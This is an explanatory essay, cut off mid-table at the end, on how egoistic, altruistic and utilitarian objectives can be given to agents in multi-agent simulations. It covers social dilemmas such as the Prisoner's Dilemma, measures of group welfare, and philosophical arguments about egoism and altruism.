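# Egoistic and Altruistic Objectives for Agents in Multi-Agent Simulations

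## Agents, payoffs and social dilemmas: the background

Under ethical egoism, an act is right when its consequences are best for the agent who does it. Under ethical altruism, the consequences must be best for everyone except that agent, and under utilitarianism, they must be best for everyone, with the agent counted equally. Philosophers developed these views for people, but each gives something to maximize, so a programmer can make it an artificial agent's goal, then simulate many such agents and record how they treat one another and how well they fare.

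### What a simulated agent is

A simulated agent is software that runs in a loop. It observes its world, chooses an action and receives a payoff, which is a number such as points scored or food gathered. The world changes according to what all the agents did, and the loop starts again. Most agents see only part of the world, such as the few grid squares around them. Game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error) describe this loop with the same mathematics but use different terms. A player's "private information" in game theory is the record of what an agent has observed and done in reinforcement learning, and a "payoff" is a "reward". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out this correspondence in detail.

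An agent's objective is the quantity that its designers build, train or instruct it to maximise, which may differ from its payoff. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, distinguishes the material payoff an agent receives from the utility it uses to compare its options. For example, an agent's payoff might be the food it receives, while its objective is the food its neighbours receive or a mixture of the two, balanced by a number called the selfishness factor.

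In much of the research, an agent's objective is by default its own payoff. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026), for example, starts from a standard definition in which every agent maximises the expected value of its own long-term payoff, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The term r₀ is the payoff at the first step, r₁ is the payoff at the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. An agent built this way is an egoist, even if its designers had no interest in ethics.

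A selfish objective does not always produce selfish behaviour. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) reports an argument by defenders of egoism that an agent with an accurate view of its own interest will avoid harming others, because society punishes harm, and will do good, because society praises it. This is optimistic because it assumes that the punishment and praise are reliable. It is much safer to claim only that an egoist helps whenever helping serves its interest. We therefore cannot infer an agent's objective from its kind acts alone.

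### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Nash equilibrium

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but if all do, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Social dilemmas lie between games where all agents share one payoff and games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Games in this middle ground are usually called "mixed-motive", as in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025).

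The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first experiment with it in 1950, persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each with an offer of freedom for informing on the other. Without the story, what remains is two agents who each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect:

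| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose A cares only about its own payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B. So two egoists who meet once get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

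Game theorists call that resting point a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain, by its own objective, by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily good for the agents. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two cells where only one agent cooperates aren't equilibria either, because the cooperator can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Both agents would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3.

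The words "by its own objective" in the definition matter because a different objective can change the result even when the payoffs stay the same. Istrate discusses an agent, loosely inspired by Kant, that rates each move by the payoff it would get if everyone made the same move. With the payoffs in the table, this agent compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates.

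Repetition can change the result too, even for egoists. A program called Tit for Tat cooperates on the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds against Tit for Tat, an agent that always defects collects 5 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 14, while an agent that always cooperates collects 30. An egoist that knew which round was the last would defect only in that one and collect 32. The most famous evidence comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the 1980s invited people to submit programs for a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with the payoffs above. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of the 63 entries working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times, each time with a different random seed. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs.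 It cooperated on 92% of its moves, and every program in the top fifteen cooperated on at least 80%. Programs were ranked only by their own points, so an egoist choosing from the list would have chosen a cooperative program. However, Knight and colleagues also found that the original field of entrants was especially favourable to Tit for Tat.

### The donation game

In the donation game, a donor bears a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. If both donate, each gets b − c. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one donates, the donor gets −c and the recipient gets b. With b = 3 and c = 1, these payoffs are 2, 0, −1 and 3.

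The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a single round mutual refusal is again the only equilibrium. Helping always lowers the helper's payoff by c, whatever the other agent does. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) calls this property "equal gains from switching". The table with 5, 3, 1 and 0 lacks it, because an agent gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator but only 1 by cooperating with a defector. Theorists often prefer the donation game because this property lets them use a single ratio, b to c, to measure how much good a sacrifice does.

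The game also extends to a population of N agents who all play it with one another. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* shows that cooperators then earn on average c + b/(N − 1) less per encounter than defectors, however many cooperators there are. The c is what a cooperator gives up in each encounter. The b/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator, which cannot give to itself, has one fewer cooperator among its partners than a defector has. In a population of 100 with b = 3 and c = 1, the difference is about 1.03.

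### Public goods and shared resources

Dilemmas in larger groups commonly take two forms. One is the public goods game, in which each agent may pay into a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the pot, and all agents share it equally, including those who paid nothing. Suppose four agents hold 10 units each and the pot doubles. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20, and if none do, each keeps 10. If only three contribute, their 30 units become 60 and every agent receives 15, so the free rider ends with 25 and the contributors with 15 each. The dilemma exists when the multiplier is greater than 1 but less than the number of agents, because contributing then benefits the group but leaves the contributor with less. Cleanup, a video-game-like version described in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), replaces the pot with a polluted river and an orchard. Apples regrow only when the river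 is clean enough, and an agent that is cleaning leaves the apples to others.

A shared resource creates the opposite temptation, to take too much. In the standard example, from Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on the "tragedy of the commons", each herdsman gains the full value of an extra cow, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the pasture. In *Harvest*-style simulations, the shared resource is a patch of apples that grow back more slowly once agents have stripped it. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) trained selfish agents in such a world. They did well early in training, but as they became more efficient at collecting apples, they exhausted the patch earlier in each episode and the group's return fell.

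The two forms also differ in whether full cooperation produces the highest total payoff. It does in the public goods game, where full cooperation means everyone contributes, but not on the commons, where it means everyone abstains and nobody benefits from the pasture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Hardin's example the total payoff can peak well short of universal restraint. A group of altruists could therefore do well in the public goods game but badly on the commons, where each would leave the apples for the others.

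### Measuring how well a group does

When all agents share a single payoff, that payoff is the natural score for the group, but mixed-motive games have no such obvious score. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) argued that no single number can adequately track a group of this sort, and introduced a set of measures that researchers still use. The first two are the sum of the agents' payoffs, called efficiency, and how equally the agents shared them. The third is how late in the episode the payoffs arrived, as a sign of whether the resource lasted, and the fourth is how much of the time agents were free from attack by others.

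Four measures of group welfare matter most for comparing egoists with altruists:

- **Total:** the sum of all payoffs.
- **Worst-off:** the lowest payoff that any agent receives.
- **Equality:** one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.
- **Survival:** the number of agents still alive at the end, in worlds where agents can die.

For N agents with payoffs R₁ to R_N, the equality formula is

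E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The numerator adds up the payoff gaps between every pair of agents, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales this sum by the group's size and total payoff. Equal payoffs give E = 1. If one agent takes everything, E falls to 1/N, which is close to 0 in a large group but 0.5 in a group of two. The formula assumes that payoffs are not negative, but in the donation game a lone giver's payoff is. If the giver loses 2 and the other agent gains 3, E is −1.5, which has no useful interpretation.

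The measures can disagree even when comparing two societies of just two agents, where each pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once. In the first society, one agent defects and the other cooperates, while in the second, both defect. To measure survival, we assume that an agent dies if its payoff is below what it needs to live.

| Measure | Exploiter and cooperator (5, 0) | Two defectors (1, 1) | Better society |
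|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 2 | First |
| Worst-off | 0 | 1 | Second |
| Equality | 0.5 | 1 | Second |
| Survivors, if an agent needs 1 to live | 1 | 2 | Second |
| Survivors, if an agent needs 2 to live | 1 | 0 | First |

The exploitative society produces more than twice as much but leaves one member with nothing. Which society does better on survival depends on how harsh the world is, because an equal split can starve everybody when food is scarce. Measuring equality also leaves out the total payoff, so two defectors with 1 each score the same as two cooperators with 3 each.

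The choice of measure is partly an ethical choice. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, quoted in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), defined the utilitarian goal as the greatest quantity of happiness among sentient beings, "without regard to their number or distribution". Ranking simulated societies by total payoff alone adopts a utilitarian standard, because the total also ignores distribution. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) observes that computer scientists commonly take the sum of individual utilities as social welfare, often without considering other conceptions of social good. Agents can also receive equal payoffs for unequal work, so *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds a measure of how evenly they share the labour, which drops to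 0 when one agent does all of it and the others free-ride.

### Four kinds of simulation

Researchers build these societies in four main ways, and an ethical doctrine enters each of them at a different place.

In a simulation with fixed rules, the programmer writes the agents' behaviour directly, as the entrants to Axelrod's tournament did. Tit for Tat, for example, has no objective, only an instruction to copy the other player. In an evolutionary simulation, behaviours that earn more become more common. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022), an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen role model, and the better the role model has done, the more likely the agent is to copy its strategy. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the objective and the agents learn by trial and error how to pursue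 it. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the task as finding optimal decision policies for two or more agents in a shared environment. In a simulation with language models, the systems behind chatbots, each agent reads a description of its situation, often with an instruction about what to aim for, and writes its decision as text.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) places 100 language-model agents on a grid based on Sugarscape, an older simulation built on fixed rules. The agents need both sugar and spice, and die if either runs out. After agreeing to a trade, an agent can still withhold the goods, so every exchange contains a small Prisoner's Dilemma. Some projects combine two of the approaches. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, language models write fixed-rule programs that then play Cleanup on the agents' behalf.

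## What egoism and altruism require of an agent toward others

Egoism and altruism both judge an act by its consequences, but they differ in whose outcomes count, and most of what each requires follows from that difference. The word "egoism" also covers claims that are not about obligation, which need to be distinguished from the ethical doctrine first.

### Psychological, ethical and rational egoism

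Psychological egoism is the claim that each person ultimately aims only at their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines ethical egoism as the claim that an agent morally ought to do something exactly when, and because, it maximises the agent's self-interest. Rational egoism makes the same claim about what an agent has reason to do, whether or not morality is involved. A person can hold one of these views without the others. For example, someone might believe that all people are selfish but wish they weren't, and an ethical egoist might believe that people are too generous.

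The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* describes psychological egoism as merely an empirical claim, so evidence can count against it. Its best-known defender, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, reinterpreted apparent kindness as selfishness. According to Fieser's *Ethical Theory* (2008), Hobbes thought that people who pity the poor are imagining themselves poor, and that people who give to charity enjoy their power over the recipient. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others is harder to explain this way. A defender can insist that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, but then every deliberate act counts as selfish, whether a soldier throws himself or someone else onto the grenade, and the claim becomes trivial.

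The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested selfish explanations of helping in experiments on people who felt strong empathy for someone in need. If these people helped only to relieve their own distress, being able to leave easily should have made them help less. If they helped only to avoid blame, secrecy should have had the same effect. Neither reduced helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the results "very bad news for psychological egoism", although it allows that subjects may have doubted that leaving the room would end their distress. The dispute doesn't arise for a simulated agent whose designer writes its objective, because the designer decides what the agent ultimately aims at.

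Rational egoism is more closely connected to simulations. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took it seriously because he thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", and he did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate aims. The main rival to rational egoism is the instrumental theory of rationality, according to which it is rational to do whatever best satisfies one's preferences. On this theory, an agent that cares about others can rationally make sacrifices for them. Game theorists use "rational" in roughly this sense, so a rational player need not be an egoist.

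Any egoist also needs to know what self-interest is. It might be pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as knowledge that benefit people whether or not they want them. Simulations usually avoid the question by treating an agent's payoff as its welfare, but a designer still has to decide whose interest the agent serves. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* describes an "egoist" kitchen robot that bakes more muffins for an obese owner because they will satisfy the owner. The robot is egoist only on the owner's behalf, since it gains nothing itself.

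### Altruism according to Comte and Fieser

The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined the word "altruism" in the nineteenth century, from *autrui*, meaning "other people". His rule was to live for others. He argued that we depend on our families as children, and that as adults we still depend on strangers for food and protection and on earlier generations for language. Even the most skilful person can repay only a small part of this debt, so Comte concluded that serving humanity is a constant duty. This is a good argument that we owe others a lot, but it is less clear why a debt, however large, should leave the debtor with no claims at all.

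Comte accepted that conclusion. He rejected individual rights and recognised only duties. He even objected to the command to love your neighbour as yourself, because it makes self-love the standard. But he thought duty and happiness coincide, because sympathy grows with exercise and is the main source of happiness.

The contemporary philosopher James Fieser's test is easier to apply to single acts. Under this test, an act is right if its consequences are "more favorable than unfavorable to everyone except the agent". The agent's own gains and losses do not count, and Saylor Academy's *Egoism* likewise describes the altruist as holding that what happens to oneself is irrelevant.

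Taken literally, Fieser's formula requires only that an act do others more good than harm. Giving a starving person a coin meets this requirement even if the giver could have provided a meal. The stricter version of altruism requires the act with the best consequences for others, which in this case is providing the meal. It is also easier to turn into an objective, because it gives an agent a quantity to maximise.

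### Utilitarianism between them

Utilitarians add the agent's well-being to everyone else's. *Utilitarianism and Ethical Egoism* (Oxford University Press) defines an act as right, on this view, if and only if no alternative produces greater total well-being.

Suppose an agent has a job worth 10 units of well-being to it, and a rival would get 11 from the same job. An egoist keeps the job, while a utilitarian and an altruist both give it up. If the rival would get only 4, the utilitarian also keeps the job, because giving it up would reduce total well-being by 6 units. The altruist still gives it up, because it considers only the well-being of others.

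In a large group, utilitarianism and altruism can be hard to tell apart. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that because other people almost always outnumber the agent, a sincere utilitarian ends up close to an altruist. In a group of 100, a utilitarian gives its own welfare only a hundredth of the total weight. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* points out that people are often better placed to help themselves than to help strangers. I know when I'm hungry and what I like to eat, but I have to find these things out about you. A utilitarian in a group of 100 can therefore justify spending more than a hundredth of its effort on itself.

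### Five cases

The doctrines are easiest to compare when they face the same choices:

1. **Helping at small cost.** A stranger is drowning, and the agent can pull them out at the cost of a wet sleeve.
2. **Helping at ruinous cost.** A grenade lands among a group of soldiers, and one of them can save the others by falling on it.
3. **Harming for gain.** The agent can take food that is worth 5 to itself and 3 to its owner.
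4. **Keeping a promise.** The agent has borrowed a book and promised to return it within a week, but would like to keep it.
5. **Looking after oneself.** The agent has one meal left, and is hungrier than its neighbour.

| Case | Egoism | Utilitarianism | Altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning stranger | Help only if the agent gets back more than the sleeve costs | Help | Help |
| Grenade | Get away | Fall on it | Fall on it |
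| Another's food | Take it, unless punishment or retaliation would cost more | Take it, if there are no further consequences | Leave it |
| Borrowed book | Return it if the lender's trust is worth more than the book | Return it if that is best for everyone, including the agent | Return it, unless breaking the promise is better for others |
| Last meal | Eat it | Eat it | Give it away, unless eating it would enable the agent to do others more good |

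The utilitarian agrees with the altruist about the stranger and the grenade, and with the egoist about the food and the meal. Most people would say that the food belongs to its owner, but none of the three treats that as a reason in itself. The altruist does leave the food where it is, but only because the owner's loss counts and its own gain does not.

### Why an egoist's duties to others can lapse

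An egoist may have many duties to other people, but all derive from its duty to itself. The usual argument starts from everyone's need for cooperation, for example in defence or friendship. If I break promises whenever it suits me, people will stop accepting them and may even attack me. I therefore do best by acting as if others' interests matter, provided they do the same for me.

This argument gives an egoist three kinds of reason to treat others well, and each can disappear:

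- **Reciprocity** gives the egoist a reason to help people who can return the favour, or who can retaliate if it does not help. It has no such reason to help a drowning stranger who will never be able to do either. It also loses this reason in its last dealing with someone, as in the final round against Tit for Tat.
- **Reputation** matters when people are watching and can act on what they see. If nobody on the shore will ever deal with the egoist again, their opinion costs it nothing.
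- **Fear of sanction** depends on the odds and the size of the penalty. If an egoist has a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 20 for taking the food, the fine costs it 2 on average, and it gains 5 by taking it. If the chance rises to one in two, the average cost is 10, and it should leave the food alone.

Egoism requires the act that is best for the agent, so when these reasons lapse, it can require bad behavior rather than merely permit it. An egoist who passes up a profitable and perfectly safe theft does wrong by its own standard.

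The cooperation argument cannot give an egoist a reason to fall on a grenade to save others. It relies on a short-term loss bringing a long-term gain, as when keeping an inconvenient promise makes people trust the next one, and someone who dies cannot receive a later gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to losses such as one's sight, for which no later cooperation can compensate.

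Egoism also ranks these derived duties differently from ordinary morality. The encyclopedia gives the example of a donor who would profit more from helping to refurbish the local opera house than from giving to famine relief. An egoist should put the opera house first, because it ranks duties by how much they benefit itself. Ordinary morality gives much more weight to how badly the recipients need help.

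Even when an egoist does the right thing by ordinary standards, its reason can look wrong. The philosopher H. A. Prichard objected that when we think we ought to save a drowning child, our reason is not that saving the child benefits us. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* describes a track-control system that reasons on behalf of a railway company when a runaway train is heading for five people. An egoist version and a utilitarian version of the system both divert the train, killing one worker instead. The utilitarian version does so because one death is better than five, and the egoist version because five deaths would bring the company much worse headlines. The egoist version would lose that reason if newspapers did not report railway accidents.

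An egoist could reply that the full benefits of cooperation come only to those who really give weight to others, not to those who pretend to. A sensible egoist would then convert to another morality for selfish reasons. Conversion would make the egoist's duties to others much more dependable, but it seems unnecessary where others cannot see motives. It could also leave the egoist worse off, because a sincere convert can no longer refuse a sacrifice just because it is not in its interest. It seems safer for the egoist to cooperate in most cases but remain free to refuse.

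### Why an altruist owes itself nothing directly

An altruist has a direct duty to help a drowning stranger. The stranger's need alone creates this duty, even if no one is watching and the stranger can never repay the help.

The ruinous case is more troubling. Everyday morality requires us to help others, but not when helping would be too burdensome. We admire the soldier who falls on the grenade, but we wouldn't normally blame one who didn't. Philosophers call such a sacrifice supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. Seven Pillars Institute's *Altruism* reports that people generally consider the altruist doctrine unacceptable because it turns supererogatory acts into duties. Milder forms of the doctrine have had more success as parts of other theories.

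Altruism and utilitarianism require different actions when the sacrifice is large and the benefit small. Suppose the grenade would only bruise the other soldiers but would kill the one who fell on it. A utilitarian would tell the soldier to stay back. Fieser's formula counts only the bruises, so it requires the soldier to fall on the grenade. The altruist can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that a living soldier will be able to help more people in future.

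An altruist's only duties to itself are those that help it serve others, and they are derived in the same way as an egoist's duties to others. Comte allowed people to satisfy their personal needs only as far as this kept them fit to serve humanity. He thought that anyone who ate more than this required was consuming food that in fairness belonged to someone else. He condemned suicide on the same principle, since he believed a person's life belongs to humanity. He also condemned the extreme self-denial of desert hermits, some of whom became too weak to kneel for prayer.

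An altruist's duty to itself can lapse as well. If an injured altruist will never be able to help anyone again, and nobody would miss it, it has no reason to eat. If an altruist is completely alone, its acts affect nobody else at the time, so under altruism it can rank them only by their effect on people it might meet later.

Altruism rules out harming others for one's own gain, since it gives that gain no weight, but it doesn't rule out harming one person to benefit others. An altruist running the railway would divert the train too, and if three neighbours were starving, it might steal from a fourth to feed them. Comte's rejection of rights is consistent with this, because rights would normally protect the fourth neighbour.

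Altruism gives no special protection to promises or to people's choices either. If A returns a book only to keep a promise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the motive as moral but not altruistic. An altruist would consider how useful the book is to the lender and how breaking the promise would affect other people's trust, and would give the book to a third person who needed it badly enough. The encyclopedia also describes a mother who thinks her adult son would benefit from her advice but keeps quiet out of respect for his independence. A strict altruist in her position would have to speak up if she was right about the benefit, unless interfering would itself make him worse off.

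### Variants that change the obligations

#### Rule egoism and enlightened self-interest

An act egoist judges one act at a time, while a rule egoist follows whichever general rules would serve it best, such as "keep your promises". That rule would make an egoist reliable only if it had no exception for occasions when breaking a promise would benefit the egoist, but a rule with that exception would serve it even better. An egoist that can recognise beneficial exceptions therefore has a selfish reason to add them to its rules, and then it behaves just like an act egoist. The two differ in practice only when the agent can't reliably identify the exceptions, or when it would lose other people's trust by looking for them.

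Enlightened self-interest is egoism that takes account of distant and indirect consequences. Against Tit for Tat, a short-sighted egoist defects at once for the extra 2 points, while an enlightened one cooperates until the last round. The novelist Ayn Rand, probably the best-known modern defender of egoism, advocated long-term, rational self-interest and rejected self-sacrifice as a moral ideal. However, a longer view cannot create a duty when the consequences will never affect the agent, so an enlightened egoist has no more reason than any other to save the friendless stranger.

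A more radical change is to redefine the agent's interest. *Egoism and altruism* (Kraut, 1998) describes an ancient form of egoism in which a person's good lies largely or entirely in acting virtuously. Cheating is then bad for the cheat even if nobody finds out. Such an egoist has much the same duties as everyone else, but the view depends on a disputed account of what is good for people. It is hard to believe that helping others must benefit a well-informed person who has no wish to do so.

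#### Altruism within a family or group

Altruism can also have a limited range. A kin altruist serves its relatives, and a group altruist serves its own group. The philosopher C. D. Broad called the common view that we owe more to people with whom we have special ties "self-referential altruism". These views are closer to everyday morality than Comte's.

Limits on whom an altruist serves matter most when insiders and outsiders compete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can swim north to save a group that includes a friend, or south to save a much larger group of strangers. Utilitarians and unrestricted altruists would swim south, while an altruist who serves only friends would swim north and would have no duty to the strangers. A strict group altruist might have to harm outsiders if that would benefit the group, so to outsiders it can look much like an egoist.

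Kin altruism can require a parent to die for a child regardless of the parent's feelings for the child, whereas an egoist should do so only if living on would be worse for the parent. Biologists also use the term "reciprocal altruism" for helping another individual who is likely to help in return. If the helper's only aim is to receive that help, the behaviour is enlightened self-interest rather than altruism.

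#### Altruism as some concern for others

In everyday speech, altruism requires much less. A driver who slows down near children because she cares about them is acting altruistically, even if she also wants to avoid a fine and is in no hurry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this altruism in the weak sense, because concern for others is at least part of the motive. Altruism in the strong sense means accepting some loss to oneself. "Pure" altruism means acting with no selfish motive, and it need not involve any loss. For example, someone too ill to use a theatre ticket can give it away purely for another person's benefit.

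The everyday altruist weighs its own welfare against that of others. It will ruin a sleeve to save someone's life, but may refuse to die to spare someone a bruise. The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought that most people are mainly selfish but make occasional exceptions, typically when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others is large, or when family, friends or favourite causes are involved. An agent that puts a small but positive weight on others' payoffs would make the first kind of exception, because a large enough benefit to others would outweigh a small loss to itself.

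### Which versions simulations use

The standard selfish agent, which maximises only its own payoff, has no built-in guilt or respect for promises, so any good behaviour toward others has to come from reciprocity, reputation or sanctions in its environment. How enlightened its self-interest is depends partly on γ, the weight it gives to later payoffs. An agent with γ close to 1 has a reason to protect a valuable relationship, while one with γ close to 0 cares almost entirely about the present. The agent also has to be able to learn or predict how others will respond, since valuing later payoffs is of little use if it cannot connect its acts with their consequences.

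The agents that researchers call altruistic are more varied. Most give some weight to others' payoffs and some to their own, which makes them altruistic in the everyday sense, or prosocial. An agent that weights the two equally is closer to a utilitarian. Only an agent that gives its own payoff no weight follows Fieser's formula. If such an agent must eat to survive, it will look after itself only if it can work out that others need it alive.

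In simulations with fixed rules, "altruist" often describes behaviour alone. An agent that always accepts a loss to benefit its neighbour may count as an altruist even though it has no objective. This follows a common usage in biology, where a mother bear that risks her life for her cubs can count as altruistic whatever her motives. This usage covers what the agent does in the situations its programmer foresaw, but not whether it would keep a promise that no longer helped anyone, or give up its last meal.

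## What happens if everyone follows the doctrine: the philosophical arguments

A doctrine can guide one agent well and still cause trouble when everyone adopts it. Philosophers have objected that egoism makes contradictory demands on rivals and leaves egoists worse off than they need be. Critics of pure altruism object that it demands too much, and that if everyone followed it, nobody would be willing to receive the altruists' gifts. A simulation can check claims about how well a doctrine's followers fare, but it can't settle whether the doctrine is consistent.

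### Does egoism contradict itself when interests conflict?

In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), Kurt Baier imagined two candidates for president, B and K. Only one can win, and each would benefit from the other's death. Under egoism, B ought to kill K, and K ought to stop B. Baier also assumed that it is wrong to prevent people from doing what they ought to do, so K's self-defence is both required and wrong.

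Baier's argument is weak at the extra assumption, which an egoist can reject because under egoism B's duty gives K no reason to stand aside. Baier therefore showed that egoism conflicts with a principle many people accept, not that it contradicts itself. Broad drew the same distinction when discussing Sidgwick's principle that we should give everyone's good equal importance. Egoism is inconsistent with that principle but not self-contradictory, and Broad thought the same was true of altruism.

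Brian Medlin argued in 1957 that an egoist who recommends egoism to everyone expresses incompatible desires, which cannot guide anyone. *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013) explains that Medlin thought people state their ultimate moral principles to express their own attitudes and to influence other people's. If an egoist tells Tom, Dick and Harry that everyone should look after himself alone, he expresses both a wish for Tom to come out on top and indifference to Tom, and the same for Dick and Harry. The egoist could escape this problem by caring only about himself, but he would then have no morality to offer others. He could also recommend selfishness because it makes people happier in general, but that is a utilitarian argument.

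John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist need only hope that each person *tries* to win, as an impartial spectator at a match might. Jesse Kalin's *In Defense of Egoism* (1970) argues that the egoist need not hope even for that. A chess player can see that her opponent ought to check her king and still hope that he misses the move. Each player is right to try to win, although only one can, and nobody thinks this makes chess contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers similarly in the case of two egoists who want the last seat at a hockey game. Egoism recommends that each take the seat, but it never recommends that both sit in it, because it doesn't rank outcomes from a neutral point of view.

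This reply seems to defeat the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves egoists with little reason to teach egoism to their rivals or to blame them for being generous, just as chess players don't point out good moves to their opponents. The encyclopedia allows that a doctrine its followers can't openly recommend may not qualify as a moral theory. *Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning* (1985) calls Kalin's defence the best to date, but argues that egoistic reasoning lacks objectivity and so fails by Kalin's own criteria. The problem of recommending egoism matters less in a simulation, where a designer can give every agent a selfish objective without any agent having to persuade another.

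Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, restated the charge using game theory. Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, while Brian wants to go only if Jane is there. Whatever they do, one of them would have done better by choosing differently. Two such egoists therefore cannot each predict the other's choice correctly and each make the best choice for themselves.

They can avoid the problem by choosing at random. Given Gauthier's values for the outcomes, Jane should go with probability 2/7 and Brian with probability 3/5. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, and John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium. At this stage, Gauthier considered the charge of inconsistency "not proven".

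Gauthier then revived the argument with a game in which three players, A, B and C, each show heads or tails. If all show heads, each wins $1, and this is the only equilibrium. But if C shows heads, A and B can win $1.50 each by both showing tails, which leaves C with nothing. If C foresees this and also shows tails, A and B do better by switching back to heads, and then so does C. Gauthier concluded that the requirements of egoism are inconsistent in this game, though he warned against reading too much into the result. The result depends on requiring A and B to coordinate for their joint advantage, since an egoist who expects the other two to show heads has no reason to change alone.

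### Why egoists might accept constraints

The charge that egoists do badly is harder to answer. Two egoists who meet once in the Prisoner's Dilemma get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if they both cooperated. This doesn't happen in a perfectly competitive market, where buyers and sellers take prices as given and selfish trading continues until nobody can gain without someone else losing. Gauthier accepts this but thinks most of social life is different, and gives pollution and the underfunding of public goods as examples.

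Hobbes's solution was to change the payoffs. He thought agreements without enforcement were only words, so people needed a sovereign with the power to punish those who broke them. Suppose a sovereign takes 3 points from every defector. Defecting now brings 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperating still brings 3 or 0, so an egoist does better by cooperating either way. Two agents who remain egoists would each give up as many as 2 points for this arrangement, since it raises their payoffs from 1 to 3.

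Gauthier proposed changing the agents instead. His "conditional cooperator" cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against those it expects to defect. If agents can recognise one another's dispositions, two conditional cooperators get 3 each. An egoist who meets one gets only 1, because the cooperator recognises it and defects. The cooperator also gets 1, as an egoist would in its place. It therefore never does worse than an egoist and sometimes does better, even if it faces such a choice only once and has no reputation to protect.

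An egoist might still do better by pretending to be a cooperator. Gauthier replied that pretence may fail if others are good at detecting it, or may be too hard to keep up. He conceded that the advantage of conditional cooperation depends on how well agents can judge one another's intentions and how many cooperators there are. An agent gains nothing by becoming a cooperator if there are no others, and it risks making mistakes.

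Another objection is that an agent who becomes a cooperator because cooperating benefits it is still an egoist, only a cleverer one. Gauthier disagreed because he defined an egoist by how it makes each choice. He called the decision to become a conditional cooperator "the egoist's last act as an egoist". A real conditional cooperator gives up the extra 2 points it could get by defecting against another cooperator, even when defecting would be safe.

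### Parfit on self-defeating theories

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit examined the self-interest theory, essentially rational egoism, which gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. He asked whether following the theory could lead people to achieve that aim less well, and distinguished several ways this might happen.

People successfully follow a theory when each does the available act that best achieves their own aims. The theory is *directly* self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well when they do this. It is *indirectly* self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well because they try to achieve them, or are disposed to try. Either failure can be *individual*, when one person's conduct or disposition frustrates that person's own aims, or *collective*, when everyone's conduct or dispositions together frustrate their aims.

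| | Individual | Collective |
|---|---|---|
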